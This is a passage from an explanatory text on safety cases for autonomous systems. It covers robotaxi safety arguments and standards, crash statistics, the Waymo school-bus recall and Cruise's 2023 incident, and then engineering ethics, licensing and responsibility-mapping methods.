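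The company then divides the top claim into sub-claims that it can support with evidence. Engineers often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses a different shape for each kind of element. A table can hold the same content.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The cars drive safely in their operational design domain | Hazard analysis, simulation, track tests, supervised miles | The tests resemble the city's traffic |
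| A car that cannot continue stops somewhere safe | Tests with deliberate faults | Nobody is under the car when it moves |
| Remote staff answer the cars' questions correctly and in time | Accuracy tests, response times, staffing plans | Staff are as accurate on a busy shift as in the test |
| Cars leave the depot only when they are fit to drive | Inspection and sensor calibration records | Technicians report faults even when the company is short of cars |
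| Emergency services can approach, disable and move a car | Joint exercises with fire crews, a dedicated phone line | Somebody answers the phone |
| Managers restrict or stop the service when the evidence turns against it | Written stopping rules, records of past decisions | Managers follow the rules when it costs money |

Each kind of evidence has its own weaknesses. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris. Its developers tested it in simulation and on a physical rig. The physical tests revealed hardware limitations that affected requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. The taxi company should therefore repeat its most important simulated tests with real cars.

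### How one assumption about people can defeat it

Texas, like other American states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. Suppose the taxis meet a stopped school bus 500 times each school day. The software handles 490 of these encounters alone and sends a remote agent a question about each of the other ten. In the company's tests, agents answered 99.9% of such questions correctly. At that rate, an agent would give a wrong answer about once every 100 school days.

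But the agents knew they were taking a test, and they handled one request at a time. Suppose they are right only 95% of the time on real afternoons, when many cars need help at once. Taxis would then illegally pass school buses about 90 times in a 180-day school year.

The cars are the same as the ones the company tested, and the test report is accurate. But the top claim depends on every sub-claim, and the one about remote staff has failed, so the top claim is false even if the cars drive safely for the rest of the journey.

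Other parts of the argument may depend on the same assumption. If the overloaded agents also guide cars after a fault and answer the fire service's phone line, the sub-claims about those tasks are also weaker on the same afternoons. A tree diagram can hide this because its branches look independent.

The company could measure the agents' accuracy during real shifts and hire more agents. It could also make the car wait until the bus retracts its stop arm, whatever the agent answers. This second fix is usually better because the safety argument no longer depends on the agent answering correctly. Until one of these fixes is in place, the company could keep its cars away from bus routes at the start and end of the school day.

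### What each standard covers

No single standard covers the whole argument. Manufacturers combine several, of which these are the main ones.

| Document and current edition | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, second edition (2018) | Hazards from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | Harm from a system that works as designed |
| ISO 21448, first edition (2022) | Harm from weaknesses in the specification or performance, including foreseeable misuse | Malfunctions and cyberattacks |
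| UL 4600, third edition (2023) | The content of a safety case for an autonomous product, including maintenance, safety culture and monitoring in service | Particular tests, and how much risk is acceptable |
| ISO/TS 5083, first edition (2025) | Design, verification and validation of Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems | Vehicles at other levels |
| AMLAS, version 1.1 (2021) | Machine-learning components, from their safety requirements to deployment | The rest of the vehicle and the company |
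| SACE, version 1 (2022) | A whole autonomous system in its environment, including what it does outside its intended conditions | Detailed assurance of machine learning, and most of the company's management |

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A driverless taxi carries nobody who can brake or steer, so its manufacturer can't lower the rating by assuming that a driver would avoid the harm.

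ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no component has broken, such as striped sunlight that delays the detection of a child. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer tries to make known hazardous scenarios acceptably rare and searches for unknown ones through testing and driving.

Researchers at the University of York wrote *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS) and *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE). AMLAS has six stages. For a car's pedestrian detector, engineers first establish what the detector does within the car. They then turn the car's safety requirements into measurable ones for the detector, such as a limit on how many video frames in a row may miss a pedestrian. Next they justify their training data, their choice of model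 and its results on separate test data. Finally, they check the detector inside the car.

AMLAS takes the car's safety requirements as given, so a detector can satisfy AMLAS even if the car responds wrongly to its output. SACE covers more of this problem by starting with the operating conditions and hazardous scenarios and using them to derive a way of operating safely. It also requires an argument about what happens when the system leaves its intended conditions.

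UL 4600 comes from UL, an American safety-standards organisation, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon led the drafting. It contains long lists of topics that a safety case must address or give a reason for omitting. This makes it the most useful of the six for the claims about remote staff, maintenance and management. But UL 4600 does not set a safety target, so a company can address every topic and still set its own target too low. Some legislatures and the United Nations have begun to write safety targets into law.

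### How many miles would prove the cars safe

A company can use statistics to calculate how far it would have to drive before its driving record could replace much of this argument.

Suppose the cars' true death rate is *r* per mile, and that deaths occur independently and at a steady rate. The Poisson distribution, which describes such rare events, gives the chance of driving *n* miles without a death as e^(−rn). To conclude with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, the company needs this chance to be no greater than 1 − *C*. Setting the two equal gives the distance:

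e^(−rn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / r

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing −ln(0.05), which is about 3, by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

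One death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Even a car whose true death rate was half the human rate could fail, because about 1.5 deaths would be expected in 275 million miles and the chance of having none would be only 22%.

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. Companies update their software often, so many of the early miles were driven with software that has since been replaced. A company that restarts its count after each update may never reach 275 million miles, but one that keeps the old miles is assuming that no update made the cars more dangerous.

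### What the robotaxi records show

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the calculation, but those miles included fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the company's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, as the human figures do.

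The table gives the two most recent comparisons of crash rates. One is Waymo's own, and the other is *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund.

| Source | Outcome | Driverless miles | Crashes | Comparison group | Difference from human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 3 | Drivers on ordinary streets in the same five areas | 95% lower (85–99%) |
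| Waymo | Any injury | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 183 | The same, adjusted for unreported crashes | 82% lower (79–85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to police | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 64 | 222 billion miles by drivers in the same areas, without motorways | 68% lower (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | Non-fatal injury | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 14 | The same | 81% lower (68–89%) |

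Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided. The crash counts in the Waymo rows are calculated from those figures, and the intervals are approximations that treat the human crash rate as exact.

The two comparisons agree well on injuries, although they cover different periods and adjust the data differently. Teoh and colleagues read the description of every crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than relying on Waymo's judgement of which crashes mattered. However, Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions, so neither comparison is fully independent.

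The wording of those descriptions can affect how a crash is classified. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify crash reports from every American operator of driverless cars. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party. The model identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only seven of them, because the model tended to follow the operator's account.

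Averages can also hide weaker results in particular cities or types of crash. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, though Waymo had driven few miles there. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but this was based on three crashes, and the true figure could be anywhere from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's more recent data show 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

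Driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Jang looked at crashes that involved an injury, a tow or a deployed airbag. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had someone inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deployed are also 82% less common, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result.

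The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or 1.1 per 50 million. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would therefore have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over the same distance.

Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, so a separate count of deaths would now be starting to be informative. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough for a significant result on deaths alone. Deaths have probably fallen too, given the large fall in serious injuries. But Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, where speeds are higher, and three crashes are very few to base any estimate on.

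These figures also cover only Waymo. Its competitors publish little or nothing about their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Even for Waymo, Teoh and colleagues warn that outperforming human drivers does not make a service safe, because the human average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Waymo accepts that its crash statistics do not settle whether its cars are safe enough, and uses its safety case to address that question.

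### The objection that safety cases become paperwork

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The defence company BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, but it missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that most of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. So they treated the safety case as a document to finish. BAE Systems presented its work as complete although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified.

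Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a claim and discount evidence against it. She recommended that they try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases make systems safer than other methods of regulation do.

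One remedy is independent assessment, which UL 4600 requires. An assessor with no stake in the launch date has less reason to accept a weak argument. But the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which supported it without checking it properly. An assessor also needs time, expertise and the power to reject the safety case.

An assessor of remote assistance also has to measure how often the agents answer correctly. Waymo reports that an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. That finding is useful evidence about how the company trains and organises its agents, but it does not show how often they are right.

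Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose a method, Assurance 2.0, in which the writers of a safety case include their doubts about it. Each reason a claim might be false is called a "defeater", and the writers must either answer it with evidence or record it as a remaining doubt. The taxi company, for example, might write that agents could be less accurate when many cars need help. An assessor who reads this can then ask for the accuracy figures from busy shifts.

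A company can also show that it uses the safety case to make decisions. If it has never delayed a software release or kept its cars off a street because of the case, the case is probably just paperwork. These remedies address much of the worry about bias if someone enforces them, but not Leveson's point about effectiveness, because nobody has done a good comparison of companies with safety cases and similar companies without them.

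### How operation can correct the argument

A safety case contains predictions about the service that companies can test once it is operating. UL 4600 requires companies to monitor safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the company must treat the related claim as doubtful.

The taxi company could have a second agent check every answer its remote staff give about a school bus. The safety case predicts one wrong answer in 20 school weeks. If the agents are right only 95% of the time, the second agent will find two or three mistakes in the first week. The company would learn that its assumption was false long before crash statistics could show it, and probably before a child was hurt.

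The other claims need indicators too. The company could count cars that left the depot with an overdue sensor check, and measure how long fire crews wait for someone to answer the phone. To test the claim about management, it could record every time the service kept running after the evidence met a written stopping rule.

Regulators also need information. Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. For example, on 23 January 2026 a Waymo car near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car. The child had minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, and the agency opened an investigation. But the order covers only crashes, so a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not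 trigger a report.

When a company finds a safety defect in vehicles already on the road, American law requires a recall. A robotaxi company owns its cars and can repair their software remotely, so it may have finished the repair before it announces the recall. Such quick updates are an advantage, since many owners of ordinary cars never respond to a recall. But a change to one part of the software can make a claim about another part false, so the company has to test each new version against the whole safety case.

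### Cruise and the missing part of the story

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further.

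The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over after such a collision normally makes sense because it clears the road, but here it was dangerous because someone was under the car. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look. The next month Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

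Cruise's conduct after the crash did it more damage. On 3 October its staff met officials from several agencies and played a video of the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, without describing it themselves. Poor internet connections kept some officials from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

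Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had withheld the video of the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors closed the robotaxi business that December.

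Cruise could change the software within weeks, but a regulator could not as easily check everything else the company had told it, because nearly all the evidence about a robotaxi in service comes from the company that runs it. Once a company leaves out the most important fact about a crash, its other reports lose much of their value, even the accurate ones.

### Investigation kept apart from blame

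Cruise was penalized for concealment, but fear of blame also discourages people from admitting honest mistakes. Aviation deals with this by separating investigation from punishment. Under international rules, accident investigators try to prevent future accidents and leave blame to others.

When the NTSB investigates a road accident in the United States, it determines the probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine a company or order a recall. American law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. NHTSA, by contrast, can order recalls and impose penalties. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents with self-driving vehicles without establishing blame or liability.

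The separation between investigation and enforcement has limits. The NTSB makes the organisations involved in an accident parties to its investigation, because they have the data and know the system. It therefore depends on them to be candid, and the threat of a penalty from NHTSA probably helps. The two jobs support each other if NHTSA punishes companies for hiding errors but not for every error they report.

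### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software update, according to the company's recall report, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The update, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

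Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. Its own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. In October its engineers noticed that these events had become more frequent and found the cause. An internal safety committee ordered an early fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. The cars had received 12 traffic citations for this behaviour by then, but had hit nobody.

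The monitoring therefore worked, but 44 days passed between the first recorded case and the start of the repair. NHTSA learned of the problem from media reports, which prompted it to begin its first investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The crash-reporting order does not cover illegal passes without a collision, so the regulator had no regular source of information about them.

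Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts. Waymo declined because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A narrower restriction, such as avoiding bus routes at the start and end of the school day, would have inconvenienced some passengers but protected children while the company found out whether the fixes worked.

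Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 cars over illegal passing of school buses, after reviewing how often human drivers do the same. Five human drivers did so in Austin on 12 January 2026. A faulty software release can spread one mistake to all 3,067 cars, rather than just one driver.

The Waymo car that passed the same bus did so for a different reason: the remote agent gave it a wrong answer. NTSB investigators are also looking at an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. The recall had addressed how the software weighed blocking a bus against waiting for it. It did not show that Waymo's cars stop for school buses, since that also depends on the remote agents.

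Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the fix, and that the agency's new investigation will look for their cause. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six more.

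Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo's statement and NHTSA's could both be true if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. But a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and the police act on it, and most schools were closed for part of the time since March. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether the number of incidents per school bus encountered fell.

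None of these incidents appears in Waymo's crash statistics, because no car hit anyone. The company can therefore have a strong injury record even though its cars have failed to stop for school buses. NHTSA's new investigation has not yet reached a finding, and the NTSB's preliminary account of the January incident does not determine the probable cause.

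## Duties of engineers and operators, and how to record them

Waymo's engineers traced the school bus error to a software update, and a committee then decided when to install the fix. People in such jobs sometimes have to choose between their employer's schedule and the safety of strangers. Professional codes describe what an engineer should do, but many people who build autonomous systems have never agreed to follow one.

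### What the codes require

The Engineering Council, which regulates the profession in Britain, wrote its *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026) with the Royal Academy of Engineering. The statement tells engineers to work only within their current competence or under competent supervision. They should communicate uncertainty and the limits of their evidence, and report unsafe practice inside or outside their workplace. They should also fully consider the risks of AI and autonomous technologies, among others.

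For example, a safety engineer who knows little about machine learning should get help before judging whether the tests of the diabetes tool are adequate. The engineer should also write in the safety case that the tool's ratings may be less reliable for deprived patients, even if the sales team would prefer a single accuracy figure.

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) *Code of Ethics for Engineers* has firmer rules about signatures. Engineers may approve only documents that conform to applicable standards. They may not sign documents on subjects outside their competence, or documents that others prepared without their direction. If a client insists on plans that break the standards, the engineer must notify the authorities and leave the project. An engineer whose judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life must tell the employer or client and any other appropriate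 authority.

An engineer can refuse to sign off on a bridge more easily than on a pedestrian detector, because they can point to the standard that the bridge design breaks. Machine learning has no agreed good practice, so a weak safety case for the detector may not break any standard. The engineer then has to base the refusal on the general duty to put public safety first, which an employer can dispute more easily than a breach of a standard.

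The Engineering Council's *Guidance on Whistleblowing* (2025) says that engineers have an ethical responsibility to act on a "material and unmanaged risk", even one outside their own work. Suppose an engineer at a robotaxi company finds that remote agents answer only 95% of questions about school buses correctly. Managers who respond by keeping the cars off bus routes are managing the risk, but if they ignore the figure, the engineer should escalate the concern.

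The guidance recommends asking an expert to test the concern, then raising it with a manager, then using the company's or industry's reporting system. Reporting internally is usually safest, but British law does not require engineers to do so before going to a regulator. The law protects workers who reasonably believe they are acting in the public interest, and it voids gagging clauses. Some other countries offer little or no protection, so engineers working on the same product in different countries may face very different risks if they speak up.

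Engineers also use AI in their own work, and Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) says that they remain responsible for the final decision. Like the doctor with the diabetes tool, an engineer who signs a hazard analysis drafted by a language model therefore needs enough time and knowledge to find the errors.

### Who is bound by them

In Britain, engineers who join a professional institution must follow its code of conduct. Those who break it face discipline, and registered engineers can lose their place on the Engineering Council's register. Most machine-learning developers can do their jobs without joining a professional body. Membership of BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, is voluntary, and its code binds only its members, who number about 70,000. The codes of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery, two large international bodies for engineers and computer scientists,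 also bind only their members.

American states license engineers, but the great majority of practising engineers have no licence, according to the trade magazine Design World. One reason is the "industrial exemption", which lets many engineers at private companies work without one. NSPE counts such exemptions in 53 states and territories, though their breadth varies. A developer who trains driving software for a robotaxi company may therefore have no licence and belong to no professional body, so that none of these codes applies to them.

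The NSPE code also applies to people, not companies, so a corporation cannot violate it. It does forbid engineers to use a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts.

### What the operator owes

An engineer's professional duties are personal and carry over from job to job, whereas the operator's duties fall on an organisation for as long as the service runs. In Britain, the operator's duties have the force of law. *What's my role?* cites the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires organisations to protect their employees and others affected by their activities, and makes some organisational failures a crime.

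Most of what an operator has to do depends on information from the manufacturer's engineers. The table shows a sensible division.

| Task | Manufacturer's engineers | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Explain where the system is unreliable | Teach staff those limits and check that they remember them |
| Staffing | State how many people the safety case assumes, and how quickly they must respond | Keep that many people on duty, including at busy times |
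| Maintenance | Specify inspections and document each software version | Carry out the inspections and record every repair, update and changed setting |
| Monitoring | Choose what to measure and what result should cause concern | Collect the measurements and pass on bad results |
| Stopping the service | Design a safe way to stop, and say when the evidence no longer supports use | Give somebody on every shift the power to stop it |

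*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about AI agents in smaller companies, argues that an organisation must give a human reviewer time, criteria, evidence, training and the authority to reject the output. Otherwise the reviewer is "formally responsible but practically powerless". A hospital that buys the diabetes tool without lengthening appointments could easily put its doctors in that position.

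Changes made during maintenance can also undo the manufacturer's safety work. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that replacing a robot's model, raising its permitted speed or fitting a different gripper can each affect a different part of the safety argument. It recommends keeping a record that links each incident to the machine's software version, safety settings and history of updates and maintenance, as well as to what the machine perceived, decided and did, and any human intervention. Without this record, an investigator may be unable to tell a manufacturer's mistake from an operator's.

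Waymo is both manufacturer and operator, so information can pass between the two roles without leaving the company. But Waymo has no independent customer who could refuse a bad release, the way a hospital can refuse a bad medical device.

### Just culture

Both engineers and operators depend on a just culture, in which people report mistakes without fear. Ryan Conmy and colleagues say its aim is to understand mistakes and avoid repeating them.

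Not every mistake should be excused. A remote agent who misreads a blurry picture of a school bus should be able to report the mistake and help redesign the question. A supervisor who watches television while responsible for a moving car is harder to excuse. Whether someone broke a rule is a poor way to judge these cases because, as Rasmussen observed, people rarely follow instructions exactly. A better test is whether a colleague with the same training and workload might well have done the same thing.

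Just culture can conflict with naming a responsible person. When a safety case names somebody for each task, investigators can use it to find the right person to question, but claimants can also use it to decide whom to sue. Ryan and colleagues note that courts may use a safety case after an accident to work out how the risk arose. Engineers who know this have a reason to write vaguely. Professional codes can add to the problem. The NSPE code requires engineers to report any alleged violation they know of, so someone who has signed a document outside their competence may be afraid to tell a colleague.

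Companies can ease the conflict by recording, before anything goes wrong, who is assigned each task and who must explain how it went. They can then handle discipline separately from the investigation. The record may also protect staff, because a court is less likely to find an engineer negligent if the engineer can show diligent work. But staff will believe the record protects them only if the company treats them accordingly.

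### Licences and named executives

NSPE wants anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same standards as a licensed engineer. For self-driving vehicles, it wants developers to employ licensed engineers to oversee testing or hire outside ones to verify it. In Britain, BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) recommends compulsory registration for technology jobs in the public sector. BCS's chief executive at the time, Rashik Parmar, had earlier told Tech Monitor that AI professionals should be licensed because, like doctors, they affect people's life chances.

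Licensing could give engineers more power to refuse unsafe work. At present, an employer can give the work to someone more willing. If the law required a licensed engineer's signature, a company could not launch without one, and any replacement engineer who signed would also risk losing their licence.

In a YouGov survey of 2,202 British adults for BCS, 85% agreed that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to join a register and follow an independent code, and 82% wanted registered or chartered professionals in high-impact AI jobs. BCS runs such a register, so it would benefit if registration became mandatory, and a poll cannot show whether registration prevents accidents.

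Opponents worry about cost and mobility. The public affairs arm of the mechanical engineers' society ASME (2014) supported keeping the industrial exemption until state boards made it easier to use a licence from one state in another, and wanted any phase-out to protect engineers already in their jobs. A related worry is that professional rules would slow growth, but a reply published in the Law Gazette argued that employers would gain from the added assurance.

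For AI, the lack of agreed practice is a bigger problem. An exam based on today's tools might soon be out of date, but a licensing board could test statistics, data quality and hazard analysis, which change more slowly. Licensing every developer would also be hard to justify when many work on small parts of a system. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* concentrates on engineers "in responsible charge" of work that could affect the public. Licensing only the engineers who approve a safety case would follow the same principle and cost much less.

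However, an engineer cannot approve extra staff or longer appointments, which is a reason to name an executive too. UKAuthority reports that BCS wants accountability to also extend to chief executives and directors who decide how AI is resourced and used. The Law Gazette article observes that finance already works this way, since regulators can fine or ban individuals as well as firms.

Naming one executive as responsible for safety could make that person a scapegoat, or lead everyone else to stop worrying about safety because it is the executive's job. A title alone achieves little if its holder, like Uber's head of operations, has no experience in safety management. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) suggests a stricter test with its "Responsibility Anchor", a person or formal role with the authority to accept or reject the remaining risk. A robotaxi executive who could stop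 the service and saw incident reports before anyone softened them would meet that test and be worth naming.

### Why a responsibility matrix is too coarse

Many companies record duties in a RACI matrix, a table that shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. As *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) explains, several people may be responsible for doing the work, but only one is accountable, with "yes or no authority" over it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a similar matrix for AI, with six groups (from leaders to affected communities) and five stages (from defining the problem to monitoring the system in use).

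In the matrix for the diabetes tool, one row might be "train the model". The data scientists are responsible, the head of product is accountable, some doctors are consulted and the hospital is informed. The matrix is useful for finding tasks that nobody has been assigned. But the row leaves out the clinics whose staff kept the patient records, because nobody asked them to do anything for the project. The matrix also cannot show how incomplete records might lead to a wrong rating, or that a doctor may have to answer for the result.

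Ryan and colleagues consider RACI inadequate because it usually assigns broad tasks, such as preparing a safety case, and is of little use for complicated supply chains or for establishing legal liability.

### Drawing responsibility as a diagram

Their alternative adds the type of responsibility to Porter and colleagues' sentence, "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. An occurrence is a decision, action or omission. The diagrams also include resources, such as a database or a warning, because people who never meet may affect each other through a resource that one produces and the other uses.

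A team that includes safety engineers, machine-learning engineers, lawyers and people who know the work builds the model in stages:

1. They list the actors, occurrences and resources involved in using the system, then work back to those involved in developing it.
2. They draw arrows showing who is responsible for what, who uses what and who is subordinate to whom. This is the planned model, in which everyone does their job.
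3. They apply guidewords, which are prompts for ways that each occurrence or resource could go wrong, and trace the effects along the arrows.
4. They change the labels on the arrows to show what each actor would then be responsible for, and add tasks that would reduce the risk.

Chemical engineers have long used guidewords to find hazards in industrial plants. The table lists the guidewords that *What's my role?* gives for occurrences, with clinical and driving examples.

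| Guideword | Example |
|---|---|
| Insufficient or partial | The developer tests the model on too few deprived patients |
| Misassigned | A doctor has to judge the quality of the training data |
| Overloaded | A doctor has to investigate every rating during a short appointment |
| Duplicated or in conflict | The program rates a patient "low" and the doctor thinks the risk is high |
| Missing | Nobody checks the programming tools for bugs |
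| Early, late or out of order | A warning sounds when the supervisor can no longer stop the car |
| Incorrect | The doctor stops a treatment that the patient needs |

When a person or institution fails in a planned duty, that duty can turn into causal responsibility, answerability or liability, whereas an AI system can only become a cause. If an analyst traces an accident to the software and stops there, the diagram contains nobody who can explain what went wrong. The analyst has to trace it further, to the people who designed, tested and approved the software. An actor who did the job properly keeps the original duty label, even if somebody was hurt.

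### A late collision warning

Ryan and colleagues' shortest example is a car that warns its supervisor about pedestrians. The table shows the planned model and the model after a collision.

| Actor | Planned task | What happened | Resulting responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Watch for pedestrians in the car's path | Insufficient | Cause |
| Driving system | Warn the supervisor | Late | Cause |
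| Supervisor | Intervene after a warning | Late | Answerable |

The supervisor is the only party in the table who can be held accountable. Suppose the designers planned a warning three seconds before impact, and the supervisor needs two seconds to respond. If the warning comes two seconds late, the supervisor has only one second left, which is too short however attentive they are. The supervisor can explain why they didn't respond in time, but someone else has to explain why the warning was late. The diagram therefore needs to include whoever set the timing requirement and whoever tested the system against it.

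If the warning is missing rather than late, the supervisor's task never begins, because that task is to intervene after a warning. The company has to decide whether the supervisor should also watch the road continuously. If so, it must allow for how bad people are at continuous monitoring.

### The diabetes predictor

The second example is a possible chain of events that starts with the uneven patient records behind the diabetes tool. Clinics keep incomplete records for ordinary patient care, which makes the training data biased. The developer then fails to train and test the program adequately, the program gives the opposite of the correct rating, and the doctor chooses the wrong treatment.

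Collecting training data was never the clinics' job, so Ryan and colleagues give the developer a new task, "compensation for bias". This is reasonable because the developer has the skills to estimate missing values. The table combines this task with others from the earlier analysis in *What's my role?*

| Problem | Added task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data is worse for deprived patients | Assess the data and compensate for bias | Developer |
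| Programming tools may contain hidden bugs | Assess the tools | Somebody the project still has to choose |
| Ratings may be wrong or contradict the doctor | Check the program's explanation, talk to the patient and put clinical judgement first | Doctor |
| Nobody knows how well the ratings will hold up in use | Follow patients' progress over time | Probably the doctor or the developer |

In the revised diagram, a developer that only partly compensates for the bias is answerable for insufficient training. The doctor is still answerable for the treatment and could be liable.

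The new task solves only part of the problem. If better-off patients supply twenty times as many records as deprived ones, a set of 21,000 records would include only 1,000 from deprived patients. Estimating missing values makes those 1,000 records more complete but adds no patients. The estimates may also be poor if the developer bases them mainly on data from better-off patients.

The doctor's tasks are the most worrying. The program's explanation lists the factors that influenced a rating, such as body mass index for high blood pressure. But some factors may carry similar weight whether the rating is high or low, in which case the list gives the doctor little information. *What's my role?* recognises that the extra checks could overload doctors and lengthen consultations. Three more minutes for each of 20 patients would add an hour. The published extract of the analysis gives the hospital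 no task, although the hospital sets appointment lengths. Assigning it the task "provide time for the checks" would be an obvious improvement.

### How far to trust the method

The examples show that the diagrams can represent links that a RACI matrix leaves out and that guidewords can lead to useful new tasks, but they do not show that the diagrams find problems other methods would miss. The Tempe example drew on an accident report. The team was developing the diabetes tool itself and had already published a study of its data problems, so the diagram mainly organised a known risk.

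Experts gave positive early feedback on Ryan and colleagues' method, but nobody has formally studied it with safety engineers in industry or tried it on a real safety case. A fair test would give several teams the same system with some tasks deliberately left unassigned. Half the teams would use the diagrams and half an ordinary hazard analysis, and researchers would compare how many gaps each group found and how long it took.

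Such a test should also measure whether teams agree. The two versions of the Tempe analysis come from largely the same people, but they differ on Uber's poor risk assessment. *What's my role?* treated Uber only as a cause, because commercial pressure might have made the failure less than voluntary. A year later, Ryan and colleagues held Uber answerable and treated the pressure as a defence its staff could offer. The later reading is more convincing, because pressure inside a company shouldn't excuse the company from explaining the failure. But if one team can change its mind, independent teams will probably disagree quite often.

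Both versions of the diagram show Uber as a single box with no named individuals, because the accident report did not name the people who assessed the risks or decided how to monitor supervisors. This is another case of many hands, and an outside analyst can do little about it. A company drawing its own diagram knows the names, and could put job titles in the safety case and keep a dated list of who held each job. The list would have to show who had real authority, or it might identify only the most junior person involved.

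### Mapping power as well as duty

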